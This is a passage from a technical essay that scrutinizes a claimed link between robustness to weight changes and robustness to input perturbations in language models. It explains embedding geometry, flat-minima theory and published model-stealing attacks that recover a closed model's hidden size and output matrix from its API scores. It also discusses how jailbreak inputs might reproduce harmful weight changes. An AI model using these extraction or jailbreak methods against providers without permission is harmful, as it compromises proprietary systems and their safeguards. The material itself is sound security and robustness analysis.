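But with $N$ = 3, replacing " France" with " Spain" in the prompt about capitals also changes the vector for the question mark, since the runs ending there include the country. A hash function also takes only whole token numbers, so it gives no row for a mixture of tokens. A researcher could relax each lookup separately, but that would allow many combinations of rows that no text can select together.

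Other designs look up vectors again after the first layer. The Engram module in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (2026) feeds n-gram vectors into deeper layers, and the paper also mentions per-layer embeddings as another design that adds capacity through very large tables. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026) adds hashed n-gram vectors to the running hidden state through a gate that depends on context. *N-Gram Memories at Two Bits* (2026), a study of compressing such tables, notes that errors in the retrieved vectors can carry through to the model's predictions.

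The later lookups undercut a step in Chen and colleagues' argument, which treats the output as a function of the first-layer vectors alone. The argument still works if someone changes a token's first-layer vector and leaves the later lookups as they were. But swapping the token itself also changes the later lookups, which a bound on the first-layer change doesn't cover.

### Whether tokens have smooth surroundings

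Full rank does not determine how the token vectors are arranged. Some theories of language models assume that they lie on a manifold, a smooth surface with the same dimension everywhere. In *Token Embeddings Violate the Manifold Hypothesis*, Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025) test this assumption one token at a time. They count how many other tokens lie within distance $r$ of a given token. On a smooth surface of dimension $m$, the count grows like $r^m$, so a plot of its logarithm against the logarithm of $r$ is a straight line with slope $m$. They reject the manifold hypothesis for that token if the slope changes significantly.

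Robinson and colleagues also tested a weaker hypothesis, that the tokens form a fiber bundle. This allows a higher dimension at short range than at long range, just as a narrow strip of paper looks two-dimensional up close and one-dimensional from far away. Under this hypothesis, the slope may fall as $r$ grows, but a significant rise rejects the hypothesis. They used a significance level of 0.001.

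| Model | Tokens | Reject manifold | Share | Reject fiber bundle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 50,257 | 68 | 0.14% | 19 |
| Llemma 7B | 32,016 | 33 | 0.10% | 1 |
| Mistral 7B | 32,016 | 40 | 0.12% | 3 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 50,254 | 54 | 0.11% | 0 |

The tests reject for about one token in a thousand, which Robinson and colleagues describe as "frequently". Without a correction for multiple testing, a significance level of 0.001 would produce about 50 false rejections each in GPT-2 and Pythia and 32 in each of the other models, close to what they found. They state that their p-values account for multiple testing, and if so, most of the rejections stand. Even if the p-values are uncorrected, multiplying the smallest in each model by the number of tokens gives 0.01 or less. So there seems to be good evidence that each model has at least one irregular token, but the evidence for dozens depends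 on how they made the correction.

Robinson and colleagues' estimates of local dimension are perhaps more telling. At short range, the middle half of GPT-2's tokens have estimates from 20 to 531, and the middle half of Pythia's from 2 to 235. Such variation is hard to reconcile with a single manifold. However, they chose the range of distances by inspecting plots for a sample of tokens, and if the true surface curves more sharply than they assumed, a rejection may only reflect the curvature. The other 99.9 percent of tokens may or may not have smooth surroundings, because a failure to reject is uninformative.

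These results are a problem for explanations that rely on moving along a surface of tokens or measuring distances within it. They don't affect the argument from rank, which uses the whole embedding space and requires only that $W$ be onto. A model can respond smoothly to small changes around a token even if its neighbours are oddly arranged.

Robinson and colleagues predict that prompts with irregular tokens will get less stable responses, but they leave the experiments to future work. They support the prediction with a theorem that a generic transformer carries irregularities in the token space through to its output, under certain conditions on the dimensions and the length of the response. The theorem is about preserving shape and, like injectivity, does not limit how far apart the outputs for two nearby inputs can be.

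The local dimensions are evidence against treating a small perturbation in embedding space as a substitute for swapping a token for a near neighbour. In Pythia, three quarters of the tokens have a short-range dimension of 235 or less in a space of 4,096 dimensions, so most directions away from a token lead to no nearby token.

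## What has been inferred about closed models from their APIs

Chen and colleagues cite *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), by Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, when they state that embedding layers are onto. Carlini and colleagues worked out the dimension of the hidden vectors in several closed OpenAI models, using only the scores the models gave to possible next tokens. For two of the models, they also recovered most of the information in the unembedding matrix, which is at the opposite end of the model from $W$.

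### Why the outputs reveal the hidden size

Let $U$ be the unembedding matrix, with $V$ rows and $d$ columns, so that a final hidden vector $h$ gives the logits $Uh$. In Llama-3.1-8B, for example, 4,096 numbers determine all 128,256 logits. Placing the logit vectors from $n$ prompts side by side gives a $V$ by $n$ matrix

$$Q=UH,$$

where the columns of $H$ are the $n$ hidden vectors. The rank of a product is at most the rank of either factor, so the rank of $Q$ never exceeds $d$, however many prompts someone tries. Once the collected logit vectors span all the directions available, every new one is a combination of the earlier ones.

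For a small example, take the transpose of the toy matrix as $U$, and suppose that three prompts lead to the hidden vectors (2, 1), (1, 3) and (−1, 2). Then

$$Q=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}2&1&-1\\1&3&2\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2&1&-1\\1&3&2\\3&4&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

An outsider who sees only $Q$ can compute its singular values, which are 6.36, 2.36 and 0. Two of them are nonzero, so the hidden vectors span two dimensions.

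Rounding errors in real outputs blur the zero. If the bottom right entry of $Q$ were 1.01 instead of 1, the smallest singular value would be about 0.003. Carlini and colleagues therefore look for the largest ratio between consecutive singular values. In the toy example, the first is 2.7 times the second, and the second is about 700 times the third, so the count is still two. (APIs return log-probabilities rather than logits, but the two differ only by a constant shared by all tokens, which is easy to remove.)

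Lemma 4.1 of Carlini and colleagues states that $d \geq \mathrm{rank}(Q)$ always holds, and that $d = \mathrm{rank}(Q)$ if $H$ and $U$ both have rank $d$. The lemma therefore assumes, and does not prove, that $U$ has full rank. They argue that this is very likely, since it fails only if all $d$ columns of $U$ happen to lie in a space of fewer than $d$ dimensions.

An outsider can't confirm the assumption from the outputs alone. If all three hidden vectors in the example were multiples of (2, 1), $Q$ would have rank 1. It would also have rank 1 if the rows of $U$ were (1, 2), (2, 4) and (3, 6), whatever the hidden vectors were. The outsider couldn't tell these two cases apart, or tell either from a model with $d$ = 1.

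However, someone who knows the true $d$ can settle the matter. The lemma's reasoning gives

$$\mathrm{rank}(Q)\;\le\;\mathrm{rank}(U)\;\le\;d,$$

so if the count from the outputs equals the true hidden size, $U$ must have full rank. This makes tests on models of known size more informative about rank than the lemma itself.

### Checks on open models

Carlini and colleagues first tried the method on six models with public weights.

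| Model | True hidden size | Size from outputs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 768 | 757 ± 1 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,600 | 1,599 ± 1 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 2,048 | 2,047 ± 1 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 4,096 | 4,096 ± 1 |
| LLaMA 7B | 4,096 | 4,096 ± 2 |
| LLaMA 65B | 8,192 | 8,192 ± 2 |

The result differs from the true size by at most one for every model except GPT-2 Small. An error of one or two hardly matters for estimating a model's size, but a count of 1,599 doesn't prove that a matrix with 1,600 columns has full rank.

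The GPT-2 Small result needs more care because GPT-2 ties its embeddings. Carlini and colleagues traced the shortfall to the model's final hidden vectors. At the default numerical precision, the vectors from 10,000 queries spanned only 757 dimensions. At 64-bit precision they spanned all 768, but the weakest dozen or so directions were much weaker than the others. This measurement shows a loss of rank in $H$ and leaves open whether $W$ has full rank, although the paper describes the *embedding matrix* in a parenthesis as having rank 757, which would mean that $W$ isn't onto.

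In *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing*, Khilar (2026) reproduced this effect in a toy model with a hidden size of 64. When Khilar confined the hidden vectors to a smaller subspace, the method returned the dimension of the subspace instead of 64. But even noise as large as the typical logit left the recovered size at 64, though the error in the recovered matrix grew in proportion to the noise. Carlini and colleagues similarly found that rounding LLaMA 7B's weights to 8 or 4 bits did not change the recovered size.

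### The closed models

With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues then applied the method to five OpenAI models that were available on 1 January 2024.

| Model | Hidden size | Cost of finding it |
|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 |

OpenAI confirmed that all five sizes were exactly right. Carlini and colleagues published the first three because OpenAI had since deprecated those models, and withheld the other two at OpenAI's request. Given the inequality above, OpenAI's confirmation is good evidence, and better evidence than the lemma, that the unembedding matrices of all five models have full rank.

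They also recovered the unembedding matrices of ada and babbage, up to a change of basis, for $4 and $12. The paper states in one sentence that this succeeded for all five models, but its results table marks the recovery as not carried out on the other three, to protect the weights. They estimated that it would cost $2,000 and $8,000 for the two GPT-3.5 models.

Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) independently made the same discovery at about the same time, in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*. Their first theorem states that logits lie in a $d$-dimensional subspace. They assume full rank for convenience, and note in a footnote that the dimension is strictly "at most" $d$. On open Pythia models with hidden sizes from 512 to 1,024, the singular values dropped exactly at $d$.

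"Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information" gives a less certain estimate of a closed model's hidden size than Carlini and colleagues do. It analyzes nearly 6,000 outputs from a February 2024 version of gpt-3.5-turbo and finds that their singular values drop somewhere between the 4,600th and the 4,650th. Because hidden sizes are traditionally powers of two, the paper guesses that the true size is 4,096 and that faulty outputs inflated the count. For example, 504 corrupted outputs would be enough to raise it from 4,096 to 4,600.

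This is possible, but the argument from powers of two is weak. OpenAI's babbage-002 has a hidden size of 1,536 and Qwen2.5-7B has 3,584, neither of which is a power of two. Both are multiples of 512, and so is 4,608, which falls within the measured range. Nobody has publicly confirmed the figure. Carlini and colleagues have a confirmed size for two related versions of the model, but they can't publish it.

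The faulty outputs also show that the method can overestimate a model's dimension. The inequality $d \geq \mathrm{rank}(Q)$ holds for exact logits, but errors in the logits can be expected only to raise the estimate. A provider could also raise it on purpose. Carlini and colleagues made GPT-2 Small, which has 768 dimensions, appear to have 1,024 by adding extra columns to its unembedding matrix and feeding them random noise. This did not materially affect the model's predictions.

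The main difference between the two papers is that Carlini and colleagues treat the result as an attack and discuss defences, whereas Finlayson and colleagues argue that providers should keep the API access that makes it possible, because customers can use that access for auditing. The subspace of possible logits depends only on $U$, and in Finlayson and colleagues' tests even successive training checkpoints of one Pythia model had different subspaces. If a closed model's logits change but its subspace doesn't, the provider has probably changed a hidden prompt or fine-tuned other layers without changing $U$.

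### Rank without singular values

The singular value decomposition of $Q$ also yields a $V$ by $d$ matrix equal to $UG$, where $G$ is an unknown $d$ by $d$ matrix. This result is in Lemma 4.2 of Carlini and colleagues, under the same full-rank assumptions as before. The lemma also states that nobody can recover $U$ exactly from the logits of a transformer with residual connections, because different parameters produce identical outputs. To check the matrices recovered from open models, Carlini and colleagues chose the $G$ that best matched the real weights. The remaining error was between 0.00003 and 0.0006, compared with 0.02 for a randomly initialized matrix.

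Because $G$ is unknown, the logit subspace can establish the rank of an output matrix but not its smallest singular value, $\sigma_{\min}$. In the toy example, doubling the first column of $U$ and halving the first entry of every hidden vector leaves the logits unchanged and the rank at 2, but raises $\sigma_{\min}$ from 1 to 1.18. A more extreme choice of $G$ could make it arbitrarily small. So even for a model with tied embeddings, this kind of recovery wouldn't bound how large an input change has to be to reproduce a given weight change.

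A second geometric fact about the outputs could in principle fill this gap. Most models normalize the hidden vector just before the unembedding matrix, which places it on a sphere (up to learned scale factors and a shift). $U$ maps this sphere to an ellipsoid whose axis lengths are proportional to the singular values of $U$, once the scale factors are multiplied into $U$. In the toy example, the sphere is a circle, and $U$ maps it to an ellipse whose half-axes are 1.73 and 1 times the circle's radius. Fitting an ellipsoid to the logits would therefore recover $U$ up to a rotation, which does not change its singular values.

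The ellipsoid is hard to fit when $d$ is large because an ellipsoid in $d$ dimensions has roughly $d^2/2$ unknown coefficients. For $d$ = 4,096, the fit needs about 8.4 million logit vectors, whereas finding the rank takes slightly more than 4,096. The computing time for the fit grows with the sixth power of $d$. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025), in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, fitted the ellipsoid for a model with one million parameters and a hidden size of 64. Their estimates of its singular values were close but slightly low, and they consider the method infeasible for production-size models.

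They did show that larger models have this geometry. Using the public weights of Olmo 2 7B, Llama 3.1, Qwen 3 8B and GPT-OSS, they measured how far each model's outputs lay from every model's ellipsoid. Each output was always closest to the ellipsoid of the model that produced it, by several orders of magnitude. Anyone with the weights can run this check, but it doesn't let an outsider estimate $\sigma_{\min}$ for a closed model.

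The algebra that applies to $U$ also applies to hidden vectors. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) shows that a model's output probabilities determine its final hidden vector up to a linear transformation. This is much less information than SIPIT needs to recover a prompt.

### Changes to the APIs, and token rankings

After Carlini and colleagues disclosed their findings, OpenAI and Google changed their APIs. The method had relied on both the log-probabilities of the top few tokens and logit bias, a setting that raises or lowers the scores of chosen tokens. OpenAI stopped logit bias from affecting the log-probabilities it reports. This makes the inference more expensive but doesn't rule it out, because Carlini and colleagues also found slower methods that use logit bias without log-probabilities.

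Providers have since restricted access further. In *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures*, Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues (2026) describe access to token probabilities as increasingly rare. They ask what an outsider could learn from an API that gives only the order of the tokens, from most to least likely.

The order of the logits alone allows a rough version of the same inference. If the logits of " Paris" and " Lyon" tend to rise and fall together across prompts, their positions in the ranking will tend to move together too. With enough rankings, one can therefore estimate the correlations between logits from the correlations between positions. Only $d$ numbers determine all the logits, so the matrix of logit correlations has rank at most $d$, and the singular values of the collected rankings show a large drop after the $d$th.

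Their theorem states that the column space of $U$ (the set of all vectors $Uh$) can be recovered as the number of rankings goes to infinity, if the hidden vectors follow a Gaussian distribution with full-rank covariance and every token's logit has the same variance. On Pythia models, the equal-variance assumption held well for most tokens, but the Gaussian assumption was only a rough approximation. They tested the method on Pythia 70M and found that the recovered matrix became more accurate with more rankings, but was less accurate with real hidden vectors than with simulated Gaussian ones.

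A provider can limit the leak by returning only the top-ranked tokens. For Olmo 3 8B, which has a vocabulary of about 100,000, the matrix recovered from rankings of the top 4,096 tokens resembled the true one less than a related model's matrix did. Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues show that hiding probabilities is not sufficient protection by itself, but they didn't apply the method to any closed model, so their paper adds no new measurement of a commercial model's rank.

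### From the output matrix to the input matrix

All of these results are about $U$. Carlini and colleagues call it the "embedding projection layer", and occasionally just the "embedding layer", which may be why Chen and colleagues cite them for a statement about $W$. The two matrices also map in opposite directions, and full rank makes $U$ injective but only its transpose onto. The citation therefore supports the statement only if the model ties its embeddings, so that $W$ is the transpose of $U$.

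If the two matrices are separate, full rank at the output doesn't imply full rank at the input. Suppose three tokens have the vectors (1, 0), (2, 0) and (3, 0). They lie on one line, so $W$ has rank 1 and isn't onto. If the model's next layer adds the square of the first entry to the second, the vectors become (1, 1), (2, 4) and (3, 9), which span the plane. If the model then passes these vectors to a $U$ of rank 2, the logits also span two dimensions. An outsider would correctly infer a hidden size of 2, and the developer could confirm it, but no relaxed input could move a token's vector off the original line.

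Nothing suggests real models look like this. The example shows only a gap in the inference that more queries of the same kind wouldn't close. Carlini and colleagues write that they see no obvious way to extend their method past the last layer, because the rest of the model is nonlinear.

Khilar argues that a better technique would not solve the problem, because many different settings of the earlier weights give exactly the same outputs. In one toy model, the inputs to an inner layer occupied only 8 of 64 dimensions, so one of the layer's weight matrices could change along 1,792 of its 2,048 dimensions without affecting any output. Khilar leaves open whether a similar result can be proved for realistic architectures. Still, the example illustrates why outsiders who can recover the last layer may not be able to recover the first.

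Tied models use the same matrix for input and output embeddings, so measurements of the output matrix also apply to the input matrix. GPT-2 ties its embeddings, and Carlini and colleagues say that GPT-3 inherited almost all of GPT-2's architecture. If OpenAI kept the embeddings tied in ada and babbage, which seems plausible, the confirmed sizes are evidence that their input matrices were onto. But Carlini and colleagues don't establish that either model ties its embeddings, or say whether the GPT-3.5 models do. Ada and babbage are also now obsolete.

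No published study appears to have measured the rank or smallest singular value of a current closed model's input embedding matrix. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 omits the architecture, including the model's size, and Google withheld similar details for PaLM 2. Carlini and colleagues put GPT-4's vocabulary at about 100,000 tokens, so if its embedding matrix is an ordinary one with a few thousand or even tens of thousands of rows, it isn't square and can't be invertible. It is probably onto, given how weak a property full rank is and what measurements of open-weight models show at the output. This extrapolates from general algebra and other models, however, and would fail for a model with a factorized embedding like ALBERT's.

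## When a weight change can copy an input change, and the reverse

A change to $W$ can copy any change to a single token's input, whatever the rank of $W$. But input changes can copy every change to $W$ only if $W$ is onto, in which case the smallest singular value of $W$ limits how large those input changes need to be.

### From input to weights

Suppose somebody changes a token's one-hot vector from $x$ to $x+\delta_x$. A weight change $\delta_W$ has the same effect on the first layer if $\delta_W x = W\delta_x$. One solution is

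$$\delta_W=\frac{(W\delta_x)\,x^\top}{\|x\|^2},\qquad\text{because}\qquad \delta_W x=(W\delta_x)\,\frac{x^\top x}{\|x\|^2}=W\delta_x.$$

The formula only requires $x$ to be nonzero, which every one-hot vector satisfies because it has length 1. For token $i$, the weight change adds $W\delta_x$ to column $i$ and leaves the other columns unchanged. In the toy matrix, with columns (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), swapping token 1 for token 3 is the input change (−1, 0, 1), and adding (0, 1) to the first column copies it. The formula also works for the rank-1 matrix with columns (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3), where adding (2, 2) to the first column copies the same swap.

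The size of this weight change, measured as the largest factor by which it stretches any vector, is $\|W\delta_x\|/\|x\|$. No smaller matrix would work, because $\delta_W$ must map a vector of length $\|x\|$ to one of length $\|W\delta_x\|$. If $\delta_x$ lies in the null space of $W$, the matching weight change is zero.

Chen and colleagues argue that a model that withstands weight changes also withstands the matching input changes. Their argument requires only that a weight change can copy an input change. For a single token, this step needs no assumption about rank.

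### From weights to input

In the other direction, $\delta_W$ is given and the unknown is $\delta_x$, in the same equation $W\delta_x=\delta_W x$. As $\delta_W$ varies, the right-hand side can be any vector in embedding space, so a solution exists for every $\delta_W$ exactly when $W$ is onto. The shortest solution comes from the pseudoinverse:

$$\delta_x=W^+\delta_W x,\qquad \|\delta_x\|\le\frac{\|\delta_W\|\,\|x\|}{\sigma_{\min}}.$$

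Suppose a weight change moves the vector of token 1 in the toy matrix from (1, 0) to (1, 0.2). The shortest matching input change is (−0.067, 0.133, 0.067). Its length is 0.16, within the bound of 0.2 that follows from $\sigma_{\min}$ being 1. Adding multiples of the null-space vector (1, 1, −1) gives all the other solutions, including (−0.2, 0, 0.2), which turns the input into a proper mixture of four fifths token 1 and one fifth token 3. But no token has the vector (1, 0.2), so no single-token text has this effect.

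If $W$ isn't onto, input changes can still copy some weight changes. Suppose $W$ has the columns (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3). The relaxed input (1.5, 0, 0) copies a weight change that moves token 1 to (1.5, 1.5). No input copies a move to (1, 1.2), and the nearest point an input can reach is (1.1, 1.1).

As before, multiplying the second row of the toy matrix by 0.001 makes the matching input change about a thousand times longer. But a model with such a matrix might well have later layers that magnify the second entry a thousandfold. In that model, a move of 0.0002 would have the same effect as a move of 0.2 did with the original matrix, and copying it would again take an input change of length 0.16. So $\sigma_{\min}$ means little unless it is compared with the size of the weight changes that do harm.

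If the input matrix of Llama-3.1-8B had the same $\sigma_{\min}$ as its unembedding matrix, 1.453, then an input change of length at most 0.07 could copy a weight change that moves a token's vector by 0.1. For comparison, the one-hot vectors of any two different tokens are 1.41 apart. If $\sigma_{\min}$ were 0.001, the required input change could be as long as 100.

For a one-token prompt, a model that withstands every change to $W$ of size up to $r$ therefore also withstands every relaxed input change of length up to $r/\|W\|$, where $\|W\|$ is the largest singular value of $W$. Conversely, if $W$ is onto, a model that withstands every relaxed input change of length up to $r$ also withstands every change to $W$ of size up to $r\sigma_{\min}$.

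### Whole prompts

A prompt of $T$ tokens is a $V$ by $T$ matrix $X$ whose columns are one-hot vectors, and its token vectors are the columns of $WX$. The input change $W^+\delta_W X$ still copies the weight change $\delta_W$ at every position, and its total length (the square root of the sum of all squared entries) is at most $\sqrt T\,\|\delta_W\|/\sigma_{\min}$. Each token gets the same change wherever it occurs, so a single table with one change per vocabulary token reproduces the effect of the altered matrix on every possible prompt.

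A weight change cannot always copy an input change to a whole prompt. A change to $W$ moves every occurrence of a token by the same vector, so it can copy an input change only if that change does the same. "What is the capital of France?" has seven different tokens, so a change to $W$ can copy any input change to it. "Is the capital of France bigger than the capital of Spain?" contains " the", " capital" and " of" twice. If an input change moves only the first " capital", no change to $W$ gives the first layer the same vectors. The least-squares approximation moves the token by the average of the input changes at its positions, so here both occurrences move half as far as the input change moves the first.

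When a prompt repeats a token, a model can be robust to changes in the embedding matrix $W$ but not to changes in the input. Suppose a model's output is the first entry of the vector at position 1 minus the first entry at position 2, and the prompt is token 1 twice. Any change to $W$ changes both entries equally, so the output stays at zero however large the change. But changing the first entry at only one position changes the output. Real prompts often repeat common words and punctuation, and chat formats repeat the markers around each message.

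Generated text causes a similar problem, since a language model reads each token it writes before choosing the next. Suppose somebody overwrites the column for " France" with the one for " Spain" to copy the effect of replacing " France" with " Spain" in a question. Given the original question, the altered model gives the same answer as the unaltered model would give about Spain, until the answer contains " France", which the altered model then reads as " Spain". To copy a weight change with input changes, someone must also alter the input for each generated token as the model reads it back.

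With tied embeddings, a weight change and the matching input change have different effects from the first generated token, because the same matrix also produces the logits. If the toy matrix is tied and the last hidden vector is (2, 1), the logit of token 1 is 2. Changing that token's vector from (1, 0) to (1, 0.2) raises the logit to 2.2, but the matching input change leaves it at 2. For the weight change to copy the input change exactly, the model would need a separate input matrix.

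So far, the altered prompt has always had as many tokens as the original. Changing $W$ doesn't change the number of token vectors, so it can't copy the insertion of a sentence. The usual workaround is a padded template, which adds placeholder tokens to the original prompt for the inserted text to overwrite. To allow any text, the placeholders must all differ from each other and from the rest of the prompt, so a 300-token insertion needs 300 different placeholders. Any guarantee would then compare the model's response to the attack with its response to the padded prompt, which may differ from its response to the original prompt.

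### From fragile weights to fragile inputs

If $W$ is onto, Chen and colleagues' argument from fragile weights to fragile inputs is correct for changes to $W$ under three conditions. First, $\delta_x$ can be any relaxed input, even one that no text produces. Second, $\delta_x$ can be as large as necessary. Third, any generated tokens and tied output matrix are handled as described above.

But they searched for harmful weight changes over all of a model's parameters, and their search doesn't determine how much of the most damaging direction lies in $W$ or whether that part alone would do any harm.

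A model can be very sensitive to one parameter and much less sensitive to its input and its other weights. Suppose its output is the first entry of $Wx$ plus $1000b$, where $W$ is the toy matrix and training has set the parameter $b$ to 0. Changing $b$ by 0.01 shifts the output by 10. An input change of length 0.01 shifts it by at most 0.014, and a change to $W$ of size 0.01 shifts it by at most 0.01. An input change can also shift the output by 10, but only if its length is at least 7.

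The argument extends to other parameters under an additional condition. Let $J$ be the matrix of derivatives of the last hidden vector (before the final normalization) with respect to all the token vectors in the prompt. For the seven-token prompt in Qwen2.5-7B, $J$ has 3,584 rows and 25,088 columns. If $J$ has full row rank, then for any sufficiently small weight change in the layers before that point, some small embedding-space perturbation has the same effect on the next-token probabilities for this prompt. To first order, the perturbation's length is at most the resulting change in the hidden vector divided by the smallest singular value of $J$. The relevant quantity is therefore the conditioning of $J$, which depends on the whole network, varies from prompt to prompt, and cannot be inferred from the rank of $W$.

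A simpler experiment would repeat the search for the worst direction with everything except $W$ frozen. If a small change to $W$ still ruined the model, we could compute the matching input change for each token, $W^+\delta_W x$, and measure its length.

Even then, the failure might not be useful to an attacker. The direction that Chen and colleagues searched for destroys all of a model's capabilities at once, so an input that copied its effect would produce garbage. Someone who wants help with a crime needs a model that no longer refuses but can still give competent answers. Harmful fine-tuning is a better analogue of such an attack, since it can remove refusals and leave other benchmark scores intact, but it also changes more than $W$.

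Chen and colleagues cite *On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial Training* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2024) for the step that compares $Wx+\delta_W x$ with $Wx+W\delta_x$. That paper presents the step as an intuition, for a linear layer in the middle of a network. The paper as a whole compares sharpness-aware minimization, which trains a model to withstand the worst small change to its weights, with adversarial training, which does the same for its inputs.

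Zhang and colleagues prove their results for a much simpler model, a linear classifier that predicts a label of +1 or −1. One input feature equals the label with probability $p$, and small input changes can't flip its sign. The other $n$ features are Gaussian with variance 1 and a mean of only $\eta$ times the label. The classifier is more robust if it puts more weight on the reliable feature. Adversarial training against input changes of size $\epsilon<\eta$ multiplies that feature's relative weight by $\eta/(\eta-\epsilon)$ compared with ordinary training. For small $\epsilon$, sharpness-aware minimization multiplies it by about $1+\tfrac{2}{3}\epsilon^2$.

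Training against weight changes helps slightly with input changes in this model. With $\epsilon$ = 0.1, sharpness-aware minimization increases the relative weight by 0.7 percent. Adversarial training produces the same increase with input changes of size $\eta/151$. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the analysis doesn't directly extend to networks with several layers, though they believe the insight does.

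### Gradients and flat minima

Networks tend to do better on new data if their training loss is flat, meaning that it hardly changes when the weights move a little. Two papers from an older line of research explain this by converting weight changes into input changes, and their conditions are stated more carefully than those in the argument about jailbreaks.

Ma and Ying (2021), in *On Linear Stability of SGD and Input-Smoothness of Neural Networks*, consider any model with a single number as its output that multiplies its input $x$ by a first-layer matrix $W$ before doing anything else. Let $g$ be the gradient of the output with respect to the product $Wx$. The gradient with respect to $W$ is then $gx^\top$, and the gradient with respect to $x$ is $W^\top g$. Both contain $g$, so for nonzero $x$

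$$\|\nabla_x f\|\;\le\;\frac{\|W\|}{\|x\|}\,\|\nabla_W f\|.$$

A model that is insensitive to small changes in its first-layer weights is therefore also insensitive to small changes in its input, unless $W$ is very large or $x$ very small. This again requires nothing of the rank. Ma and Ying don't need the reverse inequality, but it follows in the same way. If $W$ is onto, $\|W^\top g\|$ is at least $\sigma_{\min}\|g\|$, and for a one-hot input this gives

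$$\sigma_{\min}\|\nabla_W f\|\;\le\;\|\nabla_x f\|\;\le\;\|W\|\,\|\nabla_W f\|.$$

In the toy model, the length of the input gradient is always between 1 and 1.73 times that of the weight gradient. If $W$ isn't onto, $W^\top g$ can be zero while $g$ isn't, so a change in $W$ may change the output even when no small change in the input does. These inequalities are for one token. In the example where token 1 appears twice, the gradients from the two positions cancel in $\nabla_W f$ but not in the input gradient, so the upper bound fails.

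Ma and Ying connect gradients to flatness by also assuming that the loss is the squared error and that the model fits every training example exactly. The sum of the eigenvalues of the loss's second-derivative matrix then equals the average squared length of the gradient with respect to all the weights, so a flat minimum limits the average squared input gradient on the training data. Neither assumption holds for a language model, which learns by predicting probabilities and can't fit its data exactly because the same words can have several continuations.

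These statements concern infinitely small changes. For larger ones, Ma and Ying use the minimal weight change above to turn a nearby input into a nearby set of weights. They assume that, for all weights within distance $\delta$ of the trained ones, the length of the weight gradient at a training input $x$ is at most $C$ times the original gradient's length plus 1. The result then covers inputs within $\delta\|x\|/\|W\|$ of $x$. Two different one-hot vectors are 1.41 apart, so it covers a token swap only if the assumption holds up to a distance of $1.41\,\|W\|$. In the toy model this distance is 2.45, although swapping token 1 for token 3 corresponds to a weight change of size 1. For token swaps, it is better to use the actual distance between the two token vectors.

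The theorem on adversarial robustness has further conditions on training, including that the model is trained with plain stochastic gradient descent and reaches a solution where the algorithm is stable. In the theorem's simplest version, the bound grows with the square root of the product of the number of training examples and the number of parameters. For a model with 7.6 billion parameters, the parameters alone contribute a factor of about 87,000. Versions with higher-order stability conditions have smaller factors.

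One objection to any such result is that rescaling the weights can change the usual measures of flatness without changing the network's output for any input. In a network with ReLU activations, this happens when the first layer's weights are doubled and the next layer's are halved, with suitable adjustments to any bias terms. Ma and Ying reply that gradient descent keeps the layers roughly balanced. In a small image classifier, they found that the norm of the first-layer matrix rose from 1.03 to about 2.3 during training and then levelled off.

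Petzka, Kamp and colleagues (2020), in *Relative Flatness and Generalization*, build the rescaling into their measure instead. They change the input from $x$ to $x+Ax$, where $A$ is a square matrix, and use the identity

$$W(x+Ax)=(W+WA)x.$$

Because $W(x+Ax)=(W+WA)x$, the single weight change $WA$ has the same effect as changing every input $x$ by $Ax$. With one-hot inputs, column $i$ of $A$ is the change to token $i$ and can be any vector. Every $A$ has a matching weight change $WA$, whatever the rank of $W$. Copying a weight change $\delta_W$ with input changes requires solving $WA=\delta_W$ for $A$, which is possible for every $\delta_W$ only if $W$ is onto.

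Their measure, relative flatness, is

$$\kappa=\sum_{s,s'}\langle w_s,w_{s'}\rangle\,\mathrm{Tr}(H_{s,s'}),$$

where $w_s$ is row $s$ of the weight matrix and $H_{s,s'}$ contains the second derivatives of the training loss with respect to the weights in rows $s$ and $s'$. Doubling the weights multiplies the products of rows by four and, if the next layer compensates, divides the second derivatives by four, so $\kappa$ stays the same. The theorem says that input changes of relative size $\delta$, averaged over all orthogonal matrices $A$ (rotations and reflections), raise the training loss by at most about $\delta^2\kappa/2m$, where $m$ is the length of the input vector. It assumes that the weights are at a local minimum of the training loss, that the loss and the network are twice differentiable, and that the correct label stays the same for every input change of that size.

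In Petzka and colleagues' synthetic tests, the correlation between flatness and performance on new data vanished when nearby inputs had different labels. Petzka and colleagues also assume that every input has exactly one correct label, which isn't true of the next word in a text. *FAM* (2023), a later paper on using relative flatness as a penalty during training, repeats the conditions that the model is at a local minimum and that nearby inputs share a label, and adds that the training data must be representative if flatness is to predict performance on new data.

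The theorem's main limitation for jailbreaks is that it describes an average. If the loss curves in only one of $m$ directions, an attacker would choose that direction, but the average increase is only $1/m$ of the increase there. For relaxed inputs to Qwen2.5-7B, nearly all of the $m$ dimensions lie in the null space, so the average would look reassuring for almost any model.

### Prompts as weight changes

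Each transformer block has an attention layer, which brings in information from earlier tokens, followed by a small network called an MLP, which processes each position separately. *Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) shows that changing the MLP's weights can replace part of the prompt. Unlike a change to $W$, this can reproduce the effect of inserted text without placeholders.

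Let $a$ be the output of the attention layer at the current token without some piece of context, $a_C$ the output with it, and $M$ the first matrix of the MLP. The required weight change is

$$\Delta M=\frac{M(a_C-a)\,a^\top}{\|a\|^2}.$$

This is the same formula as for copying an input change, with an attention output in place of the one-hot vector. It requires only that $a$ isn't zero. Dherin and colleagues prove that this matrix has the smallest possible Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) among those that give the MLP the same internal values. The change has no effect on vectors orthogonal to $a$.

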